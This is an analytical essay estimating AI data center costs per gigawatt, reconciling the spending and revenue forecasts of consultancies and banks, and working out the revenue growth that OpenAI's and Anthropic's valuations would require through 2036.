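They don't publish the size of each part, but it can be worked out. Belt and Thomas estimate that better trading could capture 3% to 4% of the market's value, and they give that gain in dollars for each part. Dividing the low figures by 3% and the high ones by 4% gives:

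| Part | Gain from better trading | Implied market in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $12–17 billion | $0.40–0.43 trillion |
| Computing rental | $22–34 billion | $0.73–0.85 trillion |
| Tokens | $32–46 billion | $1.07–1.15 trillion |
| Sum | $66–97 billion | $2.2–2.4 trillion |

The sum matches BCG's range for the whole market, so BCG almost certainly adds the three parts and counts much of the money two or three times. End users would be spending only about $1.1 trillion of the $2.3 trillion. The 45% growth rate could still be right, because double counting doesn't change the growth rate if all the parts grow equally fast.

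BCG's implied figure for all chips in 2030 looks low, because Nvidia's data center business alone is on course to take in nearly as much, about $394 billion, in its current fiscal year. Perhaps BCG leaves out chips that hyperscalers buy for their own use. If not, its forecast implies that chip sales will barely grow while spending on the chips' output rises sharply.

### What one gigawatt costs

Lee and Greenbaum's unit costs make it possible to price a gigawatt directly. At 3.6 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling and other overhead, one gigawatt supports

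1,000,000 kW / 3.6 kW ≈ 278,000 accelerators

| Part | Calculation | Cost | Useful life | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and servers | 278,000 × $80,500 | $22.4 billion | 4–6 years | $3.7–5.6 billion |
| Data center building | 1,000 MW × $15 million | $15.0 billion | about 20 years | $0.75 billion |
| Power supply | 1,000,000 kW × $2,500 | $2.5 billion | 25 years or more | $0.1 billion or less |
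| Total | | $39.9 billion | | $4.6–6.4 billion |

Chips are 56% of the purchase price but more than 80% of the yearly cost, because they wear out or become outdated before the rest of the data center does. At today's prices, an owner who replaced them every five years would spend about $89 billion on chips over the life of a $15 billion building. Replacement also takes a larger share of the budget as the fleet grows. Keeping the 156 GW in McKinsey's forecast running would cost $580 billion to $870 billion a year in new chips, without adding any capacity.

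The $40 billion per gigawatt is close to McKinsey's average but below Citi's $50 billion. The definition of a gigawatt could explain most of the difference from Citi. If a gigawatt means the power that reaches the computing equipment, the whole site needs 1.2 GW and the cost rises to $48 billion. Real projects can cost less. Epoch AI puts Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for about 1.1 GW, or $32 billion per gigawatt, probably largely because Amazon uses its own cheaper chips.

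### More computing for each dollar

Dollars and gigawatts both understate how fast computing grows, because each new generation of chips does more work per dollar and per watt. If spending grows at rate s and performance per dollar at rate p, the computing that companies buy grows by

(1 + s) × (1 + p) − 1

If spending grows 40% a year and performance per dollar grows 35% a year, companies buy 89% more computing capacity each year. After five years, they would be spending 5.4 times as much and buying 24 times as much computing.

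Epoch AI measured performance per dollar by dividing the peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, it rose 49% a year after inflation, with a likely range of 36% to 66%. Most spending forecasts don't adjust for inflation, so the unadjusted rate of 45% suits them better. At that rate, if spending grows 40% a year, the computing capacity added each year about doubles.

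Performance per dollar improves in jumps. It rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then faster as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In 2025, each dollar bought 91% more performance than in 2024. By Epoch AI's figures, chip spending also rose 63%, to about $196 billion, so buyers got roughly 3.1 times as much computing. In a year without a new chip generation, the same spending growth would have bought only about 1.7 times as much.

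These gains are per dollar spent on chips. The gain per dollar of total investment is probably smaller, because buildings have become more expensive per megawatt. OpenAI's growth gives one indication of this smaller gain. According to Epoch AI, the company's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing grew about fourfold a year, so computing per gigawatt rose by about a third each year. If the cost of a gigawatt stayed the same, computing per dollar would also rise by about a third, close to the 35% in the example above.

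Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows the computing power of newly sold chips growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If spending grew 28% a year, as 451 Research forecasts, and performance per dollar kept rising 45% a year, that growth would slow to about 1.9-fold a year.

### Falling prices and the volume of use

Prices matter on the revenue side too. Revenue is price times volume, so if the price of AI output halves each year, 40% revenue growth requires

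1.4 / 0.5 = 2.8 times the volume

The price trend depends on whether one tracks a fixed level of quality or what customers buy. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, growing revenue 40% in a year by selling output of the same quality would take 7 to 14 times the volume.

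In Citi's *AI's Mid-Year Review* (2026), Heath Terry, the bank's head of technology research, says the cost of producing a raw token falls about 90% every seven months. But customers move to better models, which cost more. As that raw token cost fell, the price of a million output tokens from some of the best models rose from $25 to $125.

The average price probably lies between these trends. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that the number of tokens processed, both at Google and worldwide, grows about tenfold a year. Exponential View's figures imply that generative AI revenue was growing about 2.75-fold a year. Together these suggest that revenue per token falls about 72% a year. At that rate, increasing revenue by 40% in a year would require about five times as many tokens. This is a rough estimate, partly because many of the tokens are in Google's search summaries,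 which users don't pay for.

Data centers may struggle to deliver that much. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year. Its more recent measurements in *Data Insights* show capacity for agents growing 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Better software and faster memory can therefore support part of the growth in use without more chips. If demand still grows faster than capacity, prices will fall more slowly or customers will move to smaller models.

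Belt and Thomas report that the hourly rental price of an Nvidia H100 fell from about $8 in early 2024 to $1.96 in late 2025, then rose to $2.64 by April 2026. This 35% increase is a strong sign of shortage, because an older chip normally becomes cheaper to rent each year.

### Grid connections, turbines, packaging and memory

Terry estimated in July 2026 that the Western world could build about 15 GW of AI capacity that year, up from 11 GW in 2025, but needed about 25 GW. The increase from 11 GW to 15 GW is 36%. If annual construction kept growing that fast, it would reach about 52 GW in 2030, worth $2.1 trillion to $2.6 trillion at $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. That is enough for the forecasts with growth of 16% to 33% a year, but well short of Citi's $3.8 trillion.

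Citi's figure would pay for 76 to 95 GW of capacity in a single year if none of it went to replacing old chips. That is about three times the power needed for every AI chip sold through 2025. The midpoint of Nvidia's forecast, $3.5 trillion, would pay for 70 to 88 GW. The construction required is less, because much of the money would go to replacements and China would build some of the capacity, but it is still much more than the industry has ever built in a year.

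McKinsey's forecast has the opposite problem. Citi expects companies to add 29 GW in 2027, nearly the 31 GW that McKinsey expected for 2030.

Knight Frank considers access to power, not money, the main limit on growth. Companies can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, but they then need gas turbines. Lee and Greenbaum list turbines, transformers and switchgear among the equipment with long delivery times. On-site plants also cost more than shared ones and run less of the time. Power supply is about 6% of the cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity, so companies can afford to pay much more for it. Delay is the bigger problem because a late connection can leave $22 billion of chips idle.

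Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, so most of the large sites that will open in 2028 should be under construction or close to it by now. Companies can still cancel or enlarge most of the capacity planned for 2030, which limits how accurately anyone can forecast it.

**Chips and packaging.** Lee and Greenbaum name packaging, the manufacturing step that joins a processor to its memory, as a likely place for the next shortage. Chip production is still growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, and that the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled. That increase required more packaging capacity.

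The price of DDR5, a common type of memory, rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, according to a blog post by Alderson, who expects little relief until new factories open in 2028. At these prices, the industry could spend as much as forecast and still miss its capacity targets.

AI companies have also had to ration computing power. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' usage limits run out faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video service Sora while use of its coding tool surged.

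But some of the apparent shortage may come from hoarding. Belt and Thomas report that customers have reserved about 92% of new data center capacity before construction, yet some companies use as little as 5% of the computing power in the clusters they rent or own. Buyers who fear a shortage reserve more than they need. If supply improved, they would probably release some of the excess, and demand would turn out to be lower than today's orders suggest.

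### Better algorithms and the demand for computing

More computing is only one way to improve AI models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each.

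By the standards of today's data centers, 10²⁶ operations is a small amount of computation. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The largest known AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of its peak speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two days.

Kaplan's statement weakens forecasts that assume ever-larger training runs, as RAND's 327 GW forecast partly does. It also means models could keep improving for some time if construction slowed. It doesn't mean AI companies need less computing overall, because the final training run is only one use of it. Researchers also need computing to test new algorithms, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Serving customers takes more computing as use grows.

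At Anthropic, better algorithms have so far gone together with much higher demand for computing, as McKinsey assumed they would. Epoch AI finds that the company's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Demand would fall if algorithms reduced the computing needed for each task faster than use grew, for example if efficiency improved sixfold and use grew less than that.

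## What customers would have to spend to pay for the build-out

Forecasts of data center spending don't show who will pay to use the data centers. Goldman Sachs, for example, built its model of chips, buildings and power without forecasting how widely people will adopt AI. Banks and consultancies therefore calculate required revenue, the yearly income that would cover the costs of the infrastructure and give investors a stated return. Investors will earn that return only if customers spend this much, and customers may spend much less.

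### The payback condition

An owner of AI infrastructure recovers its costs and earns its return if

yearly revenue ≥ capital expenditure / useful life + operating costs + rate of return × capital

Chips, buildings and power equipment last for different periods, so the first term needs a separate calculation for each. For a gigawatt that costs about $40 billion to build, and investors who want 10% a year, the amounts are:

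| Yearly cost | Chips last 5 years | Chips last 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers ($22.4 billion) | $4.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Building ($15 billion over 20 years) | $0.75 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Power supply ($2.5 billion over 25 years) | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Operating costs | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 10% return on the capital | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Required revenue | $10.5 billion | $13.5 billion |

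The operating costs combine two estimates. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that running a rack of 72 GPUs costs about $0.2 million a year. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) calculates that a 200-megawatt site holds about 1,170 such racks, or 5,850 per gigawatt.

Shortening the life of the chips from five years to three raises required revenue by 28%. Shortening the life of the building by the same proportion, from 20 years to 12, adds only $0.5 billion, or 5%. The share of the money that goes to chips therefore matters almost as much as the total. Van Nieuwerburgh also estimates about $41 billion per gigawatt, but with $28 billion for computing equipment and only $13 billion for the building and power supply. With that split, the owner needs $11.5 billion a year if the chips last five years and $15.3 billion if they last three.

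The table is slightly too strict in one respect. It charges 10% on the full purchase price every year, although the owner gets part of the capital back each year. An owner who collected these amounts would actually earn about 15% a year on five-year chips. The equal yearly payment that gives exactly 10%, as in a mortgage, is

payment = capital × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

where r is the rate of return and n the useful life. With this formula, required revenue falls to $9.1 billion for five-year chips and $12.2 billion for three-year chips.

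But assuming equal payments is too generous in another respect, because older chips usually rent for less. If income from the chips fell 20% a year, the owner would need $11.7 billion in the first year to earn the same 10%. The table's $10.5 billion lies between the two results, so it's a reasonable round figure for a new gigawatt.

Low utilization raises the price each customer must pay, though not the total revenue the owner needs. With 278,000 accelerators per gigawatt, $10.5 billion a year comes to $4.30 per accelerator-hour if customers rent every chip around the clock, and $7.20 if they rent them 60% of the time. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, use payback analysis as one of several tests for a financial bubble, and they caution that it depends on useful lives, utilization and what customers are willing to pay, of which the formula includes only useful lives.

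### BCG's $15 billion per gigawatt

BCG estimates that each gigawatt coming online in 2026 must bring in about $15 billion a year (Estrada, 2026, *Who pays for AI's $2.6 trillion build-out?*). This is 43% higher than the figure in the first column of the table, although both assume that chips last five years.

If BCG's gigawatt counts only the power for computing equipment, not the whole site, required revenue rises to $12.6 billion, which would explain almost half of the difference. The rest may come from the businesses BCG includes. Its industry-wide yearly total covers model development and investors' returns as well as data centers and chips, so the $15 billion probably has to pay for some of the AI companies' own costs too.

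If so, $15 billion might be too low. An AI company that spent 48% to 58% of its revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in mid-2026, would need $18 billion to $22 billion from customers to pay $10.5 billion in rent.

BCG estimates that, outside China, customers across the whole industry would need to spend $2.6 trillion a year by 2030. Enterprises would account for $1.8 trillion, consumers for $366 billion, hyperscalers' own use for $204 billion, and newer technologies such as robots for $200 billion. BCG presents the $1.8 trillion as what the industry would need from enterprises, not as a forecast of what they will spend.

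In BCG's example of how customers could pay for the build-out, enterprises move $857 billion out of their existing technology budgets and add $937 billion in new money. AI's share of those budgets rises from 5% today to 25% in 2030. That fivefold increase over four years is 50% a year, before any growth in the budgets themselves. The $857 billion would come out of other technology sales. Hyperscalers sell ordinary cloud services and software, so losses there could offset some of their gains from AI.

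BCG's separate forecast of the market for AI computing implies that end users will spend about $1.1 trillion on tokens in 2030. That is less than half of the $2.6 trillion, although customers will also buy AI products not priced by the token. Clark O'Niell, who leads BCG's work on AI infrastructure, told Estrada that the larger amount is achievable, "but it's not guaranteed."

### Bain's 25% rule

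The consultancy Bain has published two estimates of the revenue required, a year apart. Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) estimates that the industry will need $2 trillion a year by 2030 to support annual capital expenditure of about $500 billion. Bain calculated that worldwide revenue would still fall $800 billion a year short even if US companies moved all their on-premises computing to the cloud and reinvested the savings from using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research.

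In September 2026, Bain raised its estimate of the revenue required to $6 trillion a year by 2031. According to *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (Dina, 2026), Bain expects capital expenditure of $1.5 trillion in 2031 and assumes that this equals 25% of the industry's revenue, in line with trends among cloud providers. The 2025 figures have the same ratio. Required revenue tripled in a year because forecast capital expenditure tripled.

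This rule doesn't account for useful life or rate of return, so it can give very different results from the payback condition. Bain expects nearly 150 GW of new data center capacity by 2030. At $10.5 billion a year per gigawatt, the owners would need about $1.6 trillion a year. The $6 trillion also has to pay for software developers, sales staff and profits further along the chain, but most of it depends on AI companies having the same ratio of investment to revenue as cloud providers. If AI remained more capital-intensive, with capital expenditure at 40% of revenue, $3.75 trillion would satisfy the rule, though investors might still get a poor return.

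Bain expects existing uses of AI to bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion by 2031, mostly from enterprises. Among new sources, chatbots that carry advertising and replace web search could add $100 billion to $200 billion or more, self-driving vehicles and other automation $400 billion, and robots and industrial simulation $900 billion. The last figure assumes that AI cuts research and manufacturing costs by 10%. The new sources add up to roughly $1.5 trillion, which leaves about $2.7 trillion of the total to come from products that nobody sells yet, such as AI-designed drugs and battery materials.

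### JPMorgan's $650 billion and $5.5 trillion

JPMorgan's estimate is the lowest of the well-known revenue requirements. In November 2025, its analysts calculated that a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would require about $650 billion of revenue a year "into perpetuity", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*. That equals about $35 a month from every iPhone user. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *How is AI being monetized?* repeats the amount as the revenue needed for a return on "current" AI investments, which sounds as if it covers only money already spent.

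JPMorgan's $650 billion a year looks too low to pay back the full investment. The bank's forecast of total investment at the time was $5.1 trillion. A 10% return on that is $510 billion a year, which leaves $140 billion for everything else. If chips and servers make up 56% of the investment, as they do in the $40 billion estimate for one gigawatt, replacing them every five years would cost about $570 billion a year. Under the payback condition above, $5.1 trillion of investment requires about $1.3 trillion of yearly revenue, twice JPMorgan's figure. The bank may have left out replacement costs or expected the chips to last much longer.

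In June 2026, JPMorgan raised its forecast for cumulative investment through 2030 to $5.5 trillion. Some news reports, including TechNews' *小摩上調預測，2030 年全球 AI 基建支出估達 5.5 兆美元* (2026), present this as spending in 2030 alone. However, *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) gives it as spending "through 2030", and JPMorgan expects hyperscalers to spend $650 billion in 2026 and more than $1.1 trillion in 2027. Reaching $5.5 trillion in 2030 alone would require a fivefold jump in three years. Under the payback condition, the cumulative investment requires about $1.45 trillion of yearly revenue.

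JPMorgan expects debt to finance $4.1 trillion of the total, or 75%. By its count, lenders already cover more than 85% of the cost of an average project. At that level, a 15% fall in the value of a data center would wipe out the owners' stake. Debt can make a project cheaper to finance, because lenders accept lower returns than shareholders, but the interest is due whether or not customers arrive.

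The analysts disagree about how worrying this is. JPMorgan considers the spending profitable for now. It expects hyperscalers' operating cash flow, the cash that their businesses bring in, to pass $900 billion by 2027, but it expects them to spend $1.1 trillion that year. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the capital expenditure of the five largest spenders is on course to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026, for the first time. BCG calls this boom more resilient than earlier ones, partly because hyperscalers have paid for much of it out of cash flow. O'Niell considers a sustained shift toward debt a sign of greater risk, and JPMorgan forecasts such a shift.

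Borrowing ahead of revenue has sometimes worked. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* At the ratio in the table, $50 billion of infrastructure needs about $13 billion of revenue a year. Anthropic took in more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though by then it had committed to far larger purchases.

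### How fast revenue would have to grow

Exponential View's run rate for generative AI was $175 billion in mid-2026, with double counting removed. A run rate from the middle of the year is close to that calendar year's revenue, so it can serve as the 2026 base:

| Requirement | Yearly revenue | Growth per year from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan (2025) | $0.65 trillion in 2030 | 39% |
| Payback condition, JPMorgan's $5.5 trillion | $1.45 trillion in 2030 | 70% |
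| Bain (2025) | $2 trillion in 2030 | 84% |
| BCG (2026) | $2.6 trillion in 2030 | 96% |
| Bain (2026) | $6 trillion in 2031 | 103% |

JPMorgan doesn't give a year for its $650 billion, so 2030 is an assumption in the table. Apart from that first row, revenue would have to grow 70% to 103% a year, while most forecasts have spending growing 16% to 45% a year. Revenue has to grow faster than investment because it starts from a much lower level.

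Generative AI revenue was recently growing about 175% a year, faster than any rate in the table, but rapid growth is harder to sustain as the amounts get larger. Revenue would just reach BCG's $2.6 trillion if, for example, it grew 150% in 2027, 100% in 2028, 80% in 2029 and 65% in 2030. Even with growth slowing each year, customers would have to spend about $1 trillion more in 2030 than in 2029.

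The $175 billion also excludes older kinds of AI, some of which run in the same data centers. Dubach puts the 2025 total for a broader class of AI products at $307 billion. Reaching $2.6 trillion in 2030 from that base would take growth of 53% a year. This comparison is probably too favorable, because much of the older revenue existed before the build-out and can't help pay for it.

Oxford Economics' *US AI is reshaping the composition of enterprise tech spending* (2026) forecasts that US enterprises will raise their AI spending from $230 billion "today" to more than $1.75 trillion by 2030. That is growth of 50% a year if "today" means 2025, and 66% if it means 2026. The firm describes yearly growth as "above 30%" through 2028, but growth near 30% from 2025 would bring spending to only about $505 billion in 2028, and spending would then have to grow 86% a year to reach the 2030 forecast.

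Oxford Economics' forecast of AI spending by US enterprises nearly equals the $1.8 trillion that BCG requires from enterprises in the whole world outside China, but the two amounts measure different things. Oxford Economics puts AI at 22% of US enterprise technology spending in 2030, which implies a US total of about $8 trillion. BCG's figures imply that IDC forecasts only about $7.2 trillion for enterprises in all the countries it covers. Oxford Economics must therefore include much more under technology spending, possibly companies' own development work.

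A good part of its total also doesn't go to data centers. IT services, such as hiring consultants to install AI systems, made up about $85 billion, or 37%, of the spending in 2025. At the same share, they would take about $650 billion of the $1.75 trillion in 2030. The remaining $1.1 trillion would still be a large contribution to the build-out, but software companies would keep some of it.

### Gartner's warning of write-downs

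In October 2026, Gartner compared spending with revenue and found that they don't match. It warned of possible write-downs of more than $3.5 trillion by the end of 2030. A company writes down, or impairs, an asset when the income it expects from the asset no longer supports its recorded value.

*The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects AI capital expenditure of $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030. To cover the spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return, data center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue over those years. Gartner expects them to get at most $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion.

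The $3.6 trillion is small because Gartner assigns at most 30% of AI revenue to infrastructure and the rest to companies that sell models, applications and services. Hong reports that total AI revenue will reach $4.4 trillion "by 2030". This must mean revenue in 2030 alone, since 30% of a cumulative $4.4 trillion would be only $1.3 trillion. Gartner is therefore fairly optimistic about customer spending, and most of the shortfall comes from the 30% limit. If infrastructure owners received half of the revenue, which is roughly the share they receive of Anthropic's, they would collect about $6 trillion.

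The $8.5 trillion is also a strict test because it requires owners to recover the full cost of their equipment by the end of 2030, when much of what they bought in 2029 and 2030 will still have years of use left. A rough calculation with the payback condition assumes that spending is $0.5 trillion in 2025 and $1 trillion in 2026, then grows 17% a year, and that each year's purchases start earning halfway through that year. With five-year chips and a 12% return, the owners would need about $5.1 trillion through 2030. Gartner's $3.6 trillion is $1.5 trillion short of that, compared with $4.9 trillion short of the stricter test.

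Ordinary depreciation would have reduced the recorded value of these assets from $7.5 trillion to about $5.1 trillion by then. A write-down of $3.5 trillion would eliminate roughly two-thirds of that. Gartner describes the $3.5 trillion as exposed but does not predict that companies will lose all of it.

The warning holds only if AI providers keep spending at their current pace. Hong reports that Gartner expects yearly spending to approach $2 trillion by 2030. That figure fits steady growth of about 17% a year better than an early jump followed by a plateau. If companies saw revenue falling short, they would probably cut spending before 2030, which would reduce the write-downs and make the spending forecast wrong. Gartner's forecasts of spending and revenue can both come true only if investors accept returns below 12% for years.

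Cooter (2026), in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*, concludes from Gartner's and Bain's work that much of the investment will never make a return. Gartner itself makes a narrower claim, that owners won't reach a 12% return before the end of 2032. Some companies may not last that long. Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently, because they lack the other businesses that would support a hyperscaler through several weak years.

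### Labor savings, own use and longer-lived chips

Defenders of the spending argue that comparisons with technology budgets are too narrow, because AI can do work that companies now pay employees to do. According to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, large firms spend about $1,000 to $3,500 per employee on software each year. Even at $3,500, BCG's $1.8 trillion would take the entire software budgets of firms with about 510 million employees. Companies could therefore realistically spend this much only if they paid for AI partly out of wages, or out of new revenue.

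Customers have little reason to buy AI that costs as much as it saves, so their savings on labor are larger than the revenue sellers earn. If sellers captured a quarter of the savings, $1.8 trillion of enterprise revenue would require $7.2 trillion of savings a year. Competition between AI companies would lower the sellers' share and raise the savings required. Bain counted reinvested savings in 2025 and still found a shortfall, and it now puts more weight on new products. Quinn (2026) argues in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* that AI must do more than boost productivity to justify the investment.

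O'Niell suggests that companies would also pay to avoid falling behind competitors. This could support spending for a few years without any measurable savings. Estrada objects that this fear is no substitute for a business case, and that customers who buy because of it can also stop quickly.

Hyperscalers also use much of the capacity themselves, and the benefits don't appear as AI revenue. For example, Google and Meta can earn more from advertising when AI improves their products. Activant Capital, which has a stake in the answer because it invests in AI companies, argues that these gains almost immediately justify the two companies' spending, and notes that cloud providers call themselves "compute starved". This is a fair objection, to some extent, to Gartner's count, which covers sales to enterprises and consumers, but less so to BCG's, which already includes $204 billion (8% of the total)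 for hyperscalers' internal use. A company that kept 10 GW for its own products would have to gain about $105 billion a year from them, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of its advertising revenue comes from AI.

If chips lasted seven years instead of five, required revenue would fall 12%, from $10.5 billion to $9.2 billion per gigawatt. That is less than half as much as it would rise if they lasted only three years. The reduction depends on the chips earning about as much in their sixth and seventh years as before, which is more likely while computing is scarce.

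Longer chip lives would also reduce the replacement sales that many spending forecasts assume. If chips lasted seven years instead of five, the owners of the 156 GW of capacity in McKinsey's forecast would earn their money back more easily, partly because they would buy about $200 billion less from Nvidia and other suppliers each year.

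## The revenue growth that OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations require

Much of the revenue needed to pay for new data centers would have to pass through OpenAI and Anthropic. In the spring of 2026, investors valued the two companies at a combined $1.8 trillion, and that total has since nearly doubled.

An ordinary valuation uses a forecast of a company's future cash flows to estimate what the company is worth today. A reverse valuation starts from the price and solves for the revenue that would justify it. That revenue is not a forecast, because investors may have paid too much or too little. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) applies this method to OpenAI and Anthropic.

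### Peterson's formula

Investors value a dollar they will receive in ten years less than a dollar today, so the formula shrinks, or discounts, future cash by the return they require. It sets the price equal to the discounted cash of the next ten years plus the discounted value of all the cash after that:

λP = Σ Rₜ × mₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ + q × R₁₀ × m₁₀ × (1 + g) / [(r − g) × (1 + r)¹⁰]

The sum runs from year 1 to year 10. Revenue grows at a constant rate, and the cash margin rises in equal steps:

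Rₜ = R₀ × (R₁₀ / R₀)^(t/10)

mₜ = m₀ + (m₁₀ − m₀) × t/10

| Symbol | Meaning | Main case |
|---|---|---|
| P | Price of the whole company | OpenAI $852 billion, Anthropic $965 billion |
| λ | Share of the price that reflects the company's operations | 1 |
| R₀ | Starting run rate | OpenAI $24 billion, Anthropic $47 billion |
| Rₜ | Revenue in year t | |
| R₁₀ | Revenue in year ten | Solved for |
| mₜ | Cash margin in year t | From −10% (m₀) to 25% (m₁₀) |
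| r | Discount rate, the yearly return investors require | 15% |
| g | Growth of cash flow after year ten | 2% |
| q | Share of the value after year ten that counts | 1 |

The cash margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs, taxes and investment, including the cost of training new models. The prices come from OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 and Anthropic's in May. OpenAI reported revenue of about $2 billion a month at the time, and Anthropic reported an annualized run rate above $47 billion. The other figures in the table are assumptions.

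In the main case, OpenAI's revenue needs to grow 49% a year for ten years, to $1.32 trillion, and Anthropic's needs to grow 41% a year over the same period, to $1.47 trillion.

Readers can check OpenAI's figure by hand. A 25% margin on $1.32 trillion leaves $330 billion of cash in year ten. If cash then grows 2% a year and investors require a 15% annual return, all the later cash is worth $330 billion × 1.02 / 0.13, or about $2.6 trillion in year ten. Dividing by 1.15¹⁰ (about 4.05) gives $640 billion today. The first ten years add about $210 billion. So 75% of OpenAI's price and 74% of Anthropic's depend on cash they would earn after 2036.

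### Which assumptions matter most

Peterson also tested a more favorable case with a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin. It requires only $347 billion from OpenAI and $386 billion from Anthropic, or growth of 31% and 23% a year. The table shows the other tests as well, most of which change one assumption at a time:

| Case | OpenAI, year ten | Growth per year | Anthropic, year ten | Growth per year |
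|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | $1.32 trillion | 49% | $1.47 trillion | 41% |
| 10% discount rate | $0.57 trillion | 37% | $0.64 trillion | 30% |
| 40% margin | $0.80 trillion | 42% | $0.88 trillion | 34% |
| 10% discount rate and 40% margin | $0.35 trillion | 31% | $0.39 trillion | 23% |
| Five years of losses, then break-even in the sixth | $1.44 trillion | 51% | $1.63 trillion | 43% |
| Half the value after year ten (q = 0.5) | $2.17 trillion | 57% | $2.39 trillion | 48% |
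| Operations worth 75% of the price (λ = 0.75) | $0.98 trillion | 45% | $1.09 trillion | 37% |

The discount rate has the largest effect because it lowers the present value of both the cash that arrives in year ten and all the cash after that. At 15%, the cash from later years adds about $1.94 to today's price for each dollar of cash in year ten. At 10%, it adds $4.92. Data center calculations often use a return of 10% to 12%, but shareholders in a young AI company take more risk than the owner of a rented building. A rate near 15% therefore seems more reasonable, though investors who already expect these companies to last would accept a lower one.

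Required revenue varies about sixfold across these tests, but OpenAI's required annual growth rate ranges only from 31% to 57%, because ten years of compounding turns small differences in growth into large differences in revenue. A claim about the revenue OpenAI must reach in 2036 is therefore much less reliable than a claim that it must grow by roughly a third to a half each year.

Doubling the starting revenue run rates lowers the revenue required in year ten by only 2% to 3%. If the horizon is five years instead of ten, the required revenue falls to $727 billion for OpenAI and $815 billion for Anthropic, but OpenAI's revenue would have to grow 98% a year and Anthropic's 77%.

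The choice of q is a judgment about competition. Setting q to 1 means assuming that both companies will keep earning a high margin indefinitely after 2036. Lowering it to 0.5 raises the required revenue by more than 60%, a larger effect than that of years of early losses.

λ corrects for the difference between the price of a company and the value of its business. Investors in private funding rounds often get preferred shares, which have protections that ordinary shares lack, so applying their price to every share can overstate the total. Some investors also sell computing to the company and may accept a high share price for the sake of those sales. Cash in the bank is part of the price too, although it has nothing to do with future revenue.

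### Prices in December 2026

Both companies are now worth more than in Peterson's main case. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on November 18, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

Anthropic's shares rose on their first day, but by November 24 they had fallen below $83, losing nearly $500 billion in market value in four trading days (Duprey, 2026, *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*). On December 4 they reached a record of $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 the same morning (每日经济新闻, 2026, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*). That afternoon they were 45% above the offering price (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). If $83 a share corresponds to a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the afternoon price corresponds to about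 $2.2 trillion.

The Financial Times gave Anthropic a much lower valuation, $1.4 trillion, at the start of December, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). For both figures to be right, Anthropic's value would have had to rise by more than half within days, so the newspaper may have counted fewer shares.

OpenAI, which is still private, discussed a valuation of about $1.4 trillion with investors in the fall but is now trying to raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Dina reports that it has given investors more time to decide. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at a lower price unless sentiment improves quickly.

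Peterson tested prices in this range by valuing OpenAI at $1.43 trillion and Anthropic at $2 trillion while keeping the spring run rates. The two companies would then need combined year-ten revenue of $5.4 trillion in the main case, or $1.4 trillion in the favorable one.

The run rates have also risen since the spring, to about $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of November and an estimated $80 billion for Anthropic at the end of October. Putting these and the December prices into Peterson's formula gives:

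| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Price, including OpenAI's planned $20 billion | $1.27 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| Starting run rate | $50 billion | $80 billion |
| Year-ten revenue, main case | $1.95 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| Growth per year, main case | 44% | 45% |
| Year-ten revenue, favorable case | $0.51 trillion | $0.88 trillion |
| Growth per year, favorable case | 26% | 27% |

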